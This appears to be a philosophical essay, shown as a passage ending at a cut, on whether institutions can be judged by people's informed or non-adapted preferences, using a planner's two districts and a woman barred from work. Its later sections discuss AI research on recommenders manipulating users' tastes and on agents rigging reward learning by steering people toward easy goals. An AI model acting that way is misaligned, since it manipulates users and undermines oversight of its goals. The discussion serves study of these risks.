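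Yudkowsky proposes a machine that acts on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The machine must also consider what people would wish if they had "grown up farther together", because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what people become in company. It acts only where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough, and a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. People's own wishes also determine which of their desires the process should count.

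### Can one adviser know every life?

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that requiring full information becomes unworkable when a person has to compare whole lives. The requirement seems modest when the missing fact is which drug cures pneumonia.

Sobel thought that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave them less able to judge another. An adviser who had already lived through many first kisses could not experience the next one as somebody who had never kissed anyone. The adviser might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering thirty years in a monastery, after dozens of other lives, may be nothing like having lived there, and Sobel suspected that the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser's outlook would also change over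 time, so a person would have a series of advisers, who might disagree.

Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995, which Norlin (1995) described in a review of her article. She considered someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no independent personality left with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubted that people need to care what their advisers want. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would, and a man without empathy might say the same of advice from an empathetic self.

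Norlin replied that Rosati had found vexing problems but had not shown that such an adviser is impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments apply only to knowing everything about one's options, and that an account could instead require knowing everything a person is capable of knowing. On whether people need to care what such an adviser says, Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counted personal ideals among a person's motivations. A man without empathy who wishes he were kinder would then have a reason to listen to the kinder adviser, but this gives no such reason to a man who is happy as he is.

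Another reply replaces the single adviser with many. In an article on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author suggested simulating versions of a person who develop from various starting times along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a parliament. No version has to live every life or lose any memories. The result depends on which versions are included. If most of the lives someone could lead would drive her insane, they noted, choosing members at random would produce a parliament made up mostly of insane versions of her.

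The simplest reply to Sobel's objection is that the adviser need not be perfect. The pseudonymous writer gwern argued in *Against utilitarianism* that the objection works only if the adviser may never make a mistake, a demand no moral system could meet. A reader commented that a day with a good book is plainly better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, which a person can know without having lived every possible life.

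This reply is good enough for most institutions. Someone who has spent a year in each of the planner's two districts can tell her something useful, even if the first year affected how they experienced the second. The planner can also have half the people start with cars and half with rail. Sobel's argument is much stronger when an institution offers a whole way of life, as a monastery does.

### Wants that information would abolish

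Idealising someone can also remove the want one hoped to learn about, a problem philosophers call the conditional fallacy. For example, a person who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it is showing. But as crazy88 and the co-author pointed out, her fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up.

It would be a serious mistake to judge a school by what people would want for themselves if they were fully informed. A fifteen-year-old may want algebra lessons, but with full information she would already know algebra, and the lessons would waste her time. By that standard, nobody would need schools or libraries. Free discussion raises the same problem. People who could already speak without fear might see little use for a law protecting dissidents, although people who are afraid to speak need one badly.

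Railton's adviser avoids the problem because the informed self says what she would want if she were about to return to the ignorant self's position. She would recommend looking up the times and taking the lessons. This seems to solve the problem completely in cases like these.

The adviser, a fully informed version of the person, may also look down on the life she is advising about. Sobel imagined an adviser whose experiences had been so much better than ordinary life that she saw it the way we might see life after severe brain damage. She might think her actual self better off dead. Gwern dismissed this as treating an ideal judge as if it had human feelings. Perhaps it need not have them, but if its reactions no longer resemble the person's, it becomes harder to explain why its advice expresses what *she* would want, which was the reason for consulting it.

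### Why improve on what people actually want?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies correcting people's wants. He was challenging the view that wanting things makes them good for people, rather than helping people detect what is already good. He compared correcting wants to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a new battery would not make the reading any more correct.

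Enoch concluded that philosophers who ground value in wants face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual wants, but doing so leads to absurd results, such as that poison is good for someone who mistakes it for gin. Idealised wants give better results, but choosing them for that reason suggests that these philosophers already have some other standard of what is good.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answered that a desire based on a mistake is for the thing as the person falsely imagines it, and not fully for the thing itself. He compared idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order to give her an accurate impression of each, all without knowing which will win. They rely on there being a fact about what each flavour tastes like, but they do not have to assume a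 further fact about which one she ought to prefer.

This seems a good reason to give people information, but it does not justify every improvement on the list. Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it. Yudkowsky excluded that want because Fred has a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have: he would rather not be moved by hatred. But both preferences are Fred's, and the philosopher Michael Smith had argued that theories which base reasons on desire cannot explain why a meta-preference should take priority over a stronger preference. Calmness and equality in discussion also need some justification beyond helping people see the options clearly.

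When judging an institution, we have a further reason to consider what people would want if they were informed, and it does not depend on any theory of value. A company that hides what its smoke does to people can make a town content with the smoke. Counting that contentment in the company's favour would reward it for the deception. Even someone who rejects idealisation as an account of what is good can accept it as a safeguard against this. Enoch later proposed a different test for adaptive preferences, based on whether injustice helped to cause them.

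### More than one good procedure

Suppose a young man is deciding whether to join the army. He will eventually read the military history, visit the hospitals, spend a month with serving soldiers and talk to people in the countries where they fought. If he begins with the soldiers, he may admire them and see everything afterwards as part of what they endure. If he begins with the hospitals, he may see the same soldiers as people who have been misled. He could enlist in one case and become a pacifist in the other, even though he has the same information in both.

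"What he would want if fully informed" doesn't specify which order to use. Nobody can pick the order that leads to the right answer either, because reflection was supposed to determine what the right answer is. Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, made this complaint about idealisation generally. He thought that nobody could choose among the possible constraints without looking at their results, or judge those results without an independent standard. Sobel's ice cream test is a fair reply where accuracy decides the matter, but it helps less with the young man, since both orders give him an accurate picture.

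Letting the young man choose the procedure himself may not help, because he may have no view about the order or may change his mind within a week. Asking which procedure his informed self would choose is circular, because the two orders produce different informed selves, and each would probably recommend the order he went through. The soldier would be glad he met the soldiers first, just as most residents of either district approved of the district they had lived in.

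Yudkowsky wrote that Fred, a hunter-gatherer in his example, would need years of education before he could design an AI, and that different possible futures of Fred would produce different designs. He called this unpredictability "spread". He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to a person when the wish is supposedly theirs. He wanted the machine to stop instead of guessing when a person's or a society's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate.

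A defender of idealisation can accept some of this variation in results. Two reasonable procedures may give different answers about the army but both imply that the young man should not spend his life drunk. The standard would then rank only some of the options. That is a serious defect in a definition of what is good for someone, which ought to cover every case, but an incomplete ranking is often enough for a judge who only wants to know whether an institution is doing people obvious harm.

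### Where reflection starts

The conditions an institution sets shape the preferences that people start with when they reflect. The institution therefore has no influence over what people would want after being informed and reflecting only if they would reach the same preferences under any conditions it could have set. Nothing in Harsanyi's, Railton's or Yudkowsky's definitions of idealised preferences guarantees this.

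In the example of the two districts, 55 people come to prefer whichever design they live with, and none of them has to be wrong about anything. A driver may know every train time and still prefer driving, because after ten years it feels like freedom to her. Harsanyi thought that people acquire many preferences largely unconsciously, as behaviour that has brought them satisfaction becomes more attractive. Learning that she came to love driving this way may not make the driver love it less.

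Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, note that some theorists require idealised preferences to keep a person's fundamental values, while others let those values change. The first approach preserves any fundamental values the institution taught. If those values can change, reflection may undo the teaching, but the result then depends heavily on which procedure of reflection is used.

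Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy offers the best prospect of undoing an institution's influence on what people want, because it directly targets desires that other people have implanted. But Brandt accepted that a desire that will not fade is not irrational. Some desires from early childhood may be too firmly rooted to fade, so they would pass his test. An institution that shapes children early and thoroughly would therefore do better by this standard than one that influences them only superficially.

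Starting points also affect what people think is worth reflecting on. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting well and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain kind of simulated grid could die out. Even with unlimited time, the two would start with different questions.

Yudkowsky's rule that people's own wishes should guide the extrapolation does not solve this, because institutions shape those wishes too. A church, for example, may teach its members both to believe and to see doubt as a temptation. Those members may then ask whoever extrapolates their wants to leave out anything they would conclude while doubting. Honoring that request would let the church protect its teaching from review, but refusing it would mean overruling the members.

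### Who writes the briefing?

Someone also has to decide what counts as good information and fair discussion, and an institution can influence even an honest inquiry through what it chose to measure years earlier. Suppose a country asks a panel of parents to judge its schools, and the education ministry prepares the briefing. Every figure may be correct, but the ministry has measured exam results for decades and has never asked forty-year-olds whether school left them curious, so the parents will discuss exam results.

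Requiring people to know all the relevant facts doesn't help until someone specifies which facts are relevant. Greaves and Lederman argue that the definition of "rationality" must not include prior claims about what is good for people, such as that counting blades of grass is worthless, because those claims would then determine the result. The definition of "relevant" must not include them either. One could limit the facts to what science knows at the time, but Don Loeb, another critic of these accounts, objected that a person's good would then depend implausibly on the science of her day. It would also depend on who had paid for that science.

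Standards of fair discussion also have histories. Geuss found it hard to believe that ancient Egyptians or medieval French serfs had been committed all along to norms on which everyone would agree in Habermas's ideal discussion. Habermas replied that anyone who seriously tries to convince another person already assumes that people should be convinced by reasons, so the ideal belongs to argument itself and not to modern Europe. This might show that threats have no place in a discussion, but it doesn't settle other questions that a practical procedure has to settle, such as how long people should talk, who should speak first, and whether a grandmother's testimony counts as evidence.

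The ministry could let outsiders run the panel. This would be an improvement because the ministry would no longer control the procedure, though it would still have shaped the parents on the panel. The outsiders would bring their own influence, as Benton's third party C did. Still, a judge can use several sets of outsiders and compare the results, while nobody can rerun the parents' childhoods to make a similar comparison.

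### What would show that reflection had worked?

The best reply to both difficulties is to check whether people formed by different institutions end up wanting the same thing after reflection. If they do, this is evidence that the result does not depend on where they began. The following invented figures show how many people out of 100 prefer the rail district, before and after a week of information and discussion.

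| | People from the car district | People from the rail district |
|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 25 | 80 |
| After reflection, if the groups converge | 61 | 60 |
| After reflection, if they do not | 32 | 77 |

If the groups converge, the gap of 55 that the districts created has almost disappeared, and the planner can say that about 60 of every 100 people would choose rail whichever district she had built. If they do not, most of her influence remains, and the standard is still partly her work even though the change from 25 to 32 is real. Deliberative polls, which bring a sample of citizens together for briefing and discussion, and statistical estimates of what better-informed people would prefer can record such changes without showing that groups formed under different conditions have converged.

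Convergence counts as evidence only if the districts caused the initial difference in what people wanted. If keen drivers had chosen to move to the car district, the planner would be comparing two sorts of people. It would be much better to assign housing by lottery. The groups should also reflect separately at first, since people in one room may agree out of politeness or because they are tired of arguing.

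Another risk is that the procedure itself produced the agreement. A persuasive chairman who loves trains could bring both groups to 60, or to 95. Organisers with opposite sympathies should repeat the discussion with new people from the same lottery and present the evidence in a different order. They could also include a question on which nobody expects agreement, such as whether people prefer tea or coffee. If everyone ends up preferring tea, the organisers should distrust the procedure's effect on opinions about trains.

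Independence requires that each person would reach the same view whichever district she came from, but people need not agree with each other. Harsanyi held that fully informed people would have the same preferences even about whose life and tastes to have. They would agree, for example, on whether they would rather be a diner who likes meat and is eating it or another who likes fish and is eating that. Greaves and Lederman deny this, at least if being informed and rational means roughly what people usually mean by it. The planner can allow informed people to differ, even if the 60 who want rail and the 40 who want cars never agree. Harsanyi mentioned that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment, although most patients would presumably choose otherwise.

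No one can grow up in both districts, so the planner has to compare similar people from each. Equal overall support for rail could hide opposite effects, since living in the car district might make young people keener on rail and old people less keen. She would therefore also have to compare the groups by age and temperament. Even then, she would have shown only that the answer does not depend on which of her two districts people grew up in. Someone judging the effect of car advertisements would need people who had grown up without them, because people in both districts may have watched them since childhood.

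Partial convergence could still be useful. Yudkowsky thought that a warning from people's extrapolated selves should need less agreement than an instruction to do something specific. People from the car and rail districts might never agree about trains but still all reject the plan with one bus a day. Before treating that rejection as independent of her influence, the planner would have to give people who had lived with the one bus the same week of information and discussion, and find that they rejected the plan too.

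## Can the objectionable influences be removed and the others kept?

Removing an institution's whole influence also removes influences that few people object to. A teacher who gets a pupil to like poetry changes what the pupil wants, and so does a therapist whose patient stops wanting to stay indoors all day. It would be odd to judge the therapy by what the patient would want if still afraid to go outside. A more selective approach leaves people's histories unchanged, including their teachers and therapists, and discounts only the wants that came about in an objectionable way.

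The philosopher John Christman wrote in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that nobody is self-made, so a theory that relies on people's own values has to explain which influences leave those values their own. This is the basic reason for removing some influences and keeping others. Christman and others have proposed tests for telling them apart, which are easiest to compare on a single case.

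Suppose Marta trains as a bookkeeper and looks forward to the work, but then her country bars women from paid work. Ten years later, she says she does not want a job. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, warns that we have to ask which options such a person is comparing. If Marta means that she would rather stay at home than break the law, she is choosing the best option she has, and she may want to be a bookkeeper as much as ever. Her preference has adapted only if she would now choose to stay at home even if the work were open to her and her neighbours would not hold it against her. Assume that she would.

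### Would the want come back?

One test comes from Elster's point that adapted wants, unlike learned ones, tend to reverse when people return to their old circumstances. If Marta starts applying for jobs after the country repeals its law, her earlier lack of interest was probably an adaptation to the law.

An observer can apply this test by watching what Marta does, without having to know her mind. But the government has to open the work first, so it can avoid the evidence by keeping the work closed. The test can also flag wants that Elster accepted. If Marta had deliberately set out to enjoy what was available, as a Stoic would, she might also go back to bookkeeping once she could.

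A more serious problem is that thorough conditioning looks like learning. Bowles took it as a sign that an institution had changed people's preferences if they kept the new ones in other settings. Under the reversibility test, the same persistence counts in the institution's favour. If Marta is still uninterested in work after thirty years at home, she may have discovered what she likes or lost the ability to imagine anything else.

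### Would she have resisted?

Christman's test concerns how the want developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. First, the person paid attention to the process and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

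If Marta could watch a film of her ten years at home, she might see herself telling a friend that office work is dull, with no reason to think so, and wish she had stopped herself. Her want would then fail the test. Or she might see herself gradually discovering how much she enjoys long days with her children, and be happy to let that happen.

This test is attractive because it lets Marta judge for herself. But if her school taught her from the age of five that decent women do not earn money, she may watch the whole film with approval. Christman rejected theories that require only that a person's wants fit together, because a brainwasher could give someone a coherent set of wants for life. His condition about self-reflection is meant to exclude such cases. But Marta's schooling could have left her able to reflect while giving her the standards she reflects with.

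Enoch thinks every test based wholly on the person's own point of view fails when oppression is deep enough. He describes a woman in a society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this and has no objection at all to her preference. Under Christman's test, the preference counts as her own, but Enoch takes her complete agreement as a sign of how deep the oppression goes.

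In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman acknowledged two further problems. What a person would have done if she had paid attention could depend on irrelevant accidents. People can also value a result while hating the process that led to it, as someone might love playing the piano but hate how her teacher taught her. Marta might have fought her exclusion if she had seen what it was doing to her, and still be right that she now prefers her life at home.

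### Hidden causes

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks for covert influence, which he defines as influence that can explain a person's want only as long as she does not know that it does. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, and people in the audience decide they want ice cream. If one of them learns about the frames, she may find other reasons to want ice cream or come to see the want as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a want that she sincerely accepts.

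A cause is not covert just because the person is unaware of it. People rarely know exactly what made them hungry, but they could find out and still want lunch for the same reason.

If Marta finds office work dull only because she cannot have it, the influence is covert. She could hardly go on finding it dull if she knew this was why. If she instead told herself that the work was closed to her and that she would learn to love what she had, she knows why her wants changed, and they pass Colburn's test. Colburn therefore explains more clearly than Elster did why deliberate adjustment differs from the fox's change of mind about the grapes.

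Open indoctrination also passes. A preacher who tells Marta every Sunday that God wants women at home hides nothing, and she can truthfully say that she stays at home because she believes him. Colburn claims only that a want must be free of covert influence to be independent, and leaves open whether more is needed, so he is not committed to approving of this. But ruling out covert influence is clearly not enough to judge an institution that teaches its values openly.

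In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner objected that Colburn had not shown that anything is wrong with wants that form covertly. Someone may be mistaken about why she first took up nursing and still be right that she finds it worthwhile. Colburn nevertheless gave the idea a larger role in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), where he proposed that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. On that view, a planner who counts satisfied preferences should leave out those with covert explanations.

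### Injustice as the cause

Enoch's own proposal is openly moral. He holds that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. Closing paid work to women violates Marta's rights, and she lost interest in the work because of it. Her preference for home therefore has less authority than it otherwise would, even if she has never deceived herself and endorses it completely. If she had given up bookkeeping because she was bad at arithmetic, this objection would not apply.

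The words "in the appropriate way" are meant to exclude cases where an injustice only incidentally causes a preference. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room that happens to contain a piano. He comes to love playing it, and still does after his release. The kidnapping caused this love, but its injustice seems incidental, so the preference is no less his own. Marta might similarly have taken up botany during her years at home. Under this test, we can accept her love of plants while questioning her indifference to paid work, even though the same law led to both. Enoch admits that he has no general account of which causal routes are appropriate and relies on our ability to recognise the odd ones.

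Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous when the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in causing it. People can also make a preference their own after the fact, perhaps by endorsing it once they understand where it came from. This relies again on the person's own judgment, so he has to add that the motives for the endorsement must not have the same defect.

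Pettigrew (2024) gives a counterexample in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* A gay man who prizes self-sufficiency finds he cannot overcome his society's homophobia alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. In time he comes to value working with others so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression directly caused this change, but it would be strange to say his new preference is not his own.

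Pettigrew also thinks that Enoch's account may be circular. He imagines a society where women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward pursuing their own interests. Women and men develop moderate preferences that match their roles, and the society satisfies those preferences. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences deserve to count, which on Enoch's account depends on whether the society is oppressive.

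The circle seems avoidable in Marta's case. A ban on women's paid work violates their rights whether or not they want to work, so a judge can establish the injustice first. The circle is much harder to avoid when nobody has violated a recognisable right and the complaint is only that an institution made people want what it offered, as with many schools and platforms. A judge who applies Enoch's test to them needs a fairly detailed theory of justice, although preference-based design appealed partly because it seemed to need so little moral theory.

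### Holt's second child

Pettigrew suggests another way to sort such cases in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He would sort them by the exact process through which unjust pressure leads to a preference.

Pettigrew's main example is Holt, who has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt agrees to have a child while still not wanting one. Raising the child then changes how Holt sees parenthood. Imaginative games that had seemed dull and repetitive now seem like a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have wanted a second child without the earlier injustice.

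He contrasts Holt with someone who becomes self-denying because her family punishes her whenever she seeks anything for herself. Wanting what they approve of is safer for her than pretending to. He also describes a patient who accepts a dangerous operation because everyone around her has taught her that unproductive lives are worthless. Threats leave people little room to make up their own minds, and one-sided information deprives them of the alternatives they need to do it well. Holt was forced into close contact with a child but could still decide what to make of the experience.

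Marta has also paid close attention to life at home, and may love it for what she found there. Her love of it might pass Pettigrew's test, but her ranking of it above paid work does not, because she has never worked as a bookkeeper and so has paid attention to only one of the two.

The test also would not settle the choice between the car district and the rail district. The 55 people who come to prefer whichever district they live in may do so by noticing what is good about it. Their preferences would then be unobjectionable in either district, but would still be opposite. Sorting preferences by their causes helps only if the ones that pass do not depend on what the institution did.

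### Whose wants get discounted?

These tests tend to disqualify the answer of a woman who says she is content with an unjust arrangement. Serene Khader, a feminist philosopher, begins *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* with researchers' descriptions of girls in sub-Saharan Africa and Vietnam, including the claim that they cannot imagine expressing their own opinions. She writes that such claims have become a staple of storytelling about women in the global South. Other feminist critics have objected to treating such women as dupes of patriarchy, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has raised similar objections in the case of disabled people who say they are content with their lives.

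Suppose a ministry surveys Marta's country about family policy and drops every preference that fails Enoch's test. It would drop Marta's preference for staying at home. Her husband may prefer having a wife at home because of the same law, but Enoch says the injustice typically has to be towards the person who holds the preference. The ban on women's work wronged Marta, not her husband, so his preference would be kept. The ministry would then be discarding the answers of the people the law harmed and keeping those of the people it benefited. Enoch was writing mainly about consent and did not propose such a survey, but anyone who used his test to filter preferences would face this problem.

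Khader still thinks institutions should respond to such preferences. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants public institutions to help oppressed people flourish by deliberating with them. This is meant to respect their agency and pursue their own deeply held desires. In Marta's case, that would mean asking her what she wants and why instead of inferring it from her history.

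Enoch's reply to the general worry is that a defect in a preference is not a defect in the person's agency. He also distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word about one's life. Overriding Marta would deprive her of the last word, whatever had shaped her preference. He concedes that it is often very hard to know whether someone's preference has really adapted, and that finding out could require a morally unacceptable intrusion.

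These replies suggest using the tests more narrowly. The government should not be able to cite Marta's contentment as evidence that its law is good, because the law produced that contentment. But that is no reason to push her into an office. A judge can discount a preference as evidence for an institution and still let the person live by it.

### Blocking one route

The tests identify wants to distrust but don't supply replacements. If a judge discounts Marta's preference for home, that doesn't show she would otherwise want to be a bookkeeper. A method from computer science does supply a replacement.

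*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considers systems such as those that recommend articles to readers. A system that earns a point for every click can do well by finding articles that people like, or by making their tastes more predictable. The paper aims to remove the incentive for the second without specifying which tastes people ought to have.

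The method starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let *a* be the institution's action, Z the wants of the people affected, and U the score. The action affects the score both through the service people receive and through its effect on what they want. An ordinary system chooses *a* to maximise U(*a*, Z(*a*)), where Z(*a*) is the wants that the action produces. A system with a path-specific objective instead maximises U(*a*, Z(*d*)), where *d* is a default action. Its score still depends on the service it provides, but is calculated using the wants people would have had under the default.

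In the two-district example, the score is the number of people out of 100 who prefer the district the planner built. With a path-specific objective, she scores both districts by the same default wants. The car district wins 55 to 45 if the default is what people wanted before building, and 75 to 25 if it is what they would want after living in the car district. The rail district wins 80 to 20 if the default is what they would want after living there.

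Once the planner has fixed the default wants, she can't raise her score by changing what people want. The plan with one bus a day, which scored 90 by making people lose interest in travel, would score very badly if hardly anyone had wanted it beforehand. But the choice between cars and rail now depends entirely on the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how wants would develop under some trustworthy policy or, failing that, assuming a rule for how they change or freezing them as they are. The default wants must not depend on the action being evaluated, so the planner can't score each district by the wants it produces. This requirement still doesn't determine which default she should use.

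A system of this kind still responds when wants change for other reasons. In one illustration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and scores 10 points. A robot whose score is calculated as if the person were still on the path takes the long way round and scores 1. But if the person falls in by accident, this robot will use the short path. Similarly, a school designed this way would respond to a pupil's new interest in poetry but gain nothing by having caused it.

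Removing a system's incentive to change people does not stop it from changing them. Researchers tested this in a simulation of article recommendations in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in their tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, even when the system chose articles at random. The method keeps people safe only if their preferences are what the researchers call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They doubt that anyone can prove this in general. If the articles a person finds most interesting also happen to radicalise him, a system with no incentive to radicalise him may still do so.

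Scoring the rail district by the wants people would have had without it also raises a problem of evidence, because the planner has to combine the railway from one world with residents' wants from a world where it was never built. Except for single-step effects, experiments alone cannot determine such quantities, but a simulation can, as can further assumptions about how the causes work.

The diagram also does not separate good influences from bad ones. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the designer decides which parts of the world are too delicate to use as a means, and the method then blocks every route from the action through them. If a school's designer included all of a pupil's wants, the school would get no credit for its poetry lessons. A finer diagram could separate the route through attention from the route through fear and cut only the second. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's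 2001 definition of path-specific effects allows this, because it lets one choose individual arrows. But someone would still need a test like Christman's or Enoch's to decide which arrow to cut, and a way to measure how much of Marta's change of mind came through each route.

### Wants about wants

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) criticised path-specific objectives on similar grounds. People sometimes welcome a change in what they like, even when a recommender causes it. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit from a service that gradually changed his taste, but we cannot distinguish this from manipulation using a causal diagram alone.

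They made the same complaint about Micah Carroll and colleagues' method, which penalises a recommender for causing "unnatural" shifts in preferences. Carroll's group counted a shift as natural if random recommendations would have produced it. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations changed people's tastes too, which is another reason for caution.

Ashton and Franklin propose learning people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which preferences to have, and using them to decide which changes are welcome. A recommender that could predict how an item would affect someone could ask her permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and two co-authors added that people care about *how* their preferences change. Someone may be glad to come to like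 exercise through practice but object if a company tricks her into liking it. They thought that a weak meta-preference should not always override a strong ordinary preference.

This handles the pupil and the therapist's patient well, if both wanted to change. Marta's case is less clear, because at twenty-five she might have been horrified to learn that she would stop wanting to work, but at forty she may be glad that she no longer wants to.

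Institutions can also shape meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could set out to change people's meta-preferences and then claim permission for everything else. They did not know how easy this would be.

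Colburn recounts an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up to believe in obeying her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wants. If we follow this meta-preference, she should get rid of the one want that her upbringing failed to suppress. Pettigrew describes how a person's first-order preferences can adapt to the available options, then their preferences about those preferences can adapt too, and so on at each higher level.

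One possible safeguard is to record meta-preferences early. A platform could ask each new user how she would like her tastes to change and then follow her answer. The record would be uninfluenceable, because nothing the platform did later could change what she had said. But a user who joined at seventeen would still be bound by that answer at forty. If she were allowed to revise it then, the platform would have had twenty-three years to influence the revision.

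## Can "the institution cannot influence it" be defined exactly?

A platform cannot later influence a wish that a user recorded on joining. But most of the standards considered so far require a judge to work out what people would want after reflection, or under a different law, and the institution may be able to affect the answer. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, the AI researchers Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) gave definitions precise enough to test whether the institution can do so.

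They were writing about machines. Programmers often cannot write down exactly what a machine should aim at, so they let it learn its goal from people. If the machine acts while still learning, and can affect those people, it may do best by steering them towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Institutions can be in much the same position.

### From machines to planners

| Symbol | In the paper | For the planner of the two districts |
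|---|---|---|
| *a*, *o* | An action, and the observation that follows | Building a district, and what residents then say and do |
| *h* | A history: all the actions and observations in order | The complete record, from the first plan to the last survey |
| π | A policy: a rule for choosing the next action | Her strategy, including what she builds and whom she asks |
| μ | An environment: how the world responds to any action | How these residents would respond to anything she might do |
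| ξ | A prior: how likely each environment is at the start | Her initial beliefs about the residents |
| R | A reward function: a score for every complete history | A verdict about what people want, used to score outcomes |
| ρ | A learning process: it turns a history into probabilities for reward functions | The rule for reaching a verdict, such as "go by a survey taken after ten years" |

The most important entry for judging institutions is the environment, μ. It specifies how residents would respond to every action the planner could take, including those she never takes. If 80 of every 100 residents would prefer rail after living in the rail district, that fact is part of μ even if she builds for cars. She can't change μ, because her policy only affects which possible history happens.

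A learning process is riggable if the verdict the agent should expect depends on its policy. Suppose the planner's rule is to survey residents after ten years. Then 80 will favour rail if she builds for rail, and 25 if she builds for cars, so she can change the result by 55. If the rule is to survey them before she builds, 45 will favour rail whatever she plans to do, so she can't change the result.

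### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who is deciding between banking and medicine. The child can ask either parent and will adopt that parent's answer. Banking is easier to do well at, so the child will score 10 if the goal is to be a banker but only 1 if it is to be a doctor.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Then the child learns nothing by asking and chooses a career by choosing a parent. Now suppose that asking the mother also loses the child one point, whichever career is the goal. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her is worse than asking the father by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

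An agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this, choosing something certain to be worse by every standard it might end up with. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some reassignment of the scores. A public agency would make such a sacrifice if it paid for a campaign to lower people's expectations and the campaign itself did nobody any good.

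To state the condition exactly, let e(*h*) be the average of the reward functions that the rule gives after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. (Pr stands for probability here, since P(c) already stands for preferences.) The process is unriggable if the expected verdict,

sum over *h* of Pr(*h* | π, ξ) × e(*h*),

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point in the history.

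Now suppose that the parents agree with each other, but the child doesn't know what they think. Asking either parent reveals something that was true before the child asked. This process is uninfluenceable, which means that the verdict depends only on facts about the environment and the agent's actions can do no more than reveal them. Formally, there has to be some rule η that assigns verdicts directly to environments, so that for every history

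Pr(R | *h*, ρ) = sum over μ of Pr(R | η, μ) × Pr(μ | *h*, ξ).

The first term on the right contains no actions. The second is ordinary learning, since it is the probability of each environment given what has happened.

In the last version, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, the child hears "banker" and becomes certain of banking. This environment is still possible at that point, so η must assign banking to it. If the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor", η must assign medicine to the same environment, by the same reasoning. No rule can do both, so there is no prior fact about the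 right career for the child to discover.

The child follows the same rule in all three versions, and only the child's beliefs about the parents differ. So nobody can certify a public consultation as unriggable just by reading its procedure. If a ministry must consult one of two parents' associations and knows nothing about either, its choice does not change the result it should expect, but once it knows how each will answer, it can pick the result by picking the association.

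### Swapping goals at chess

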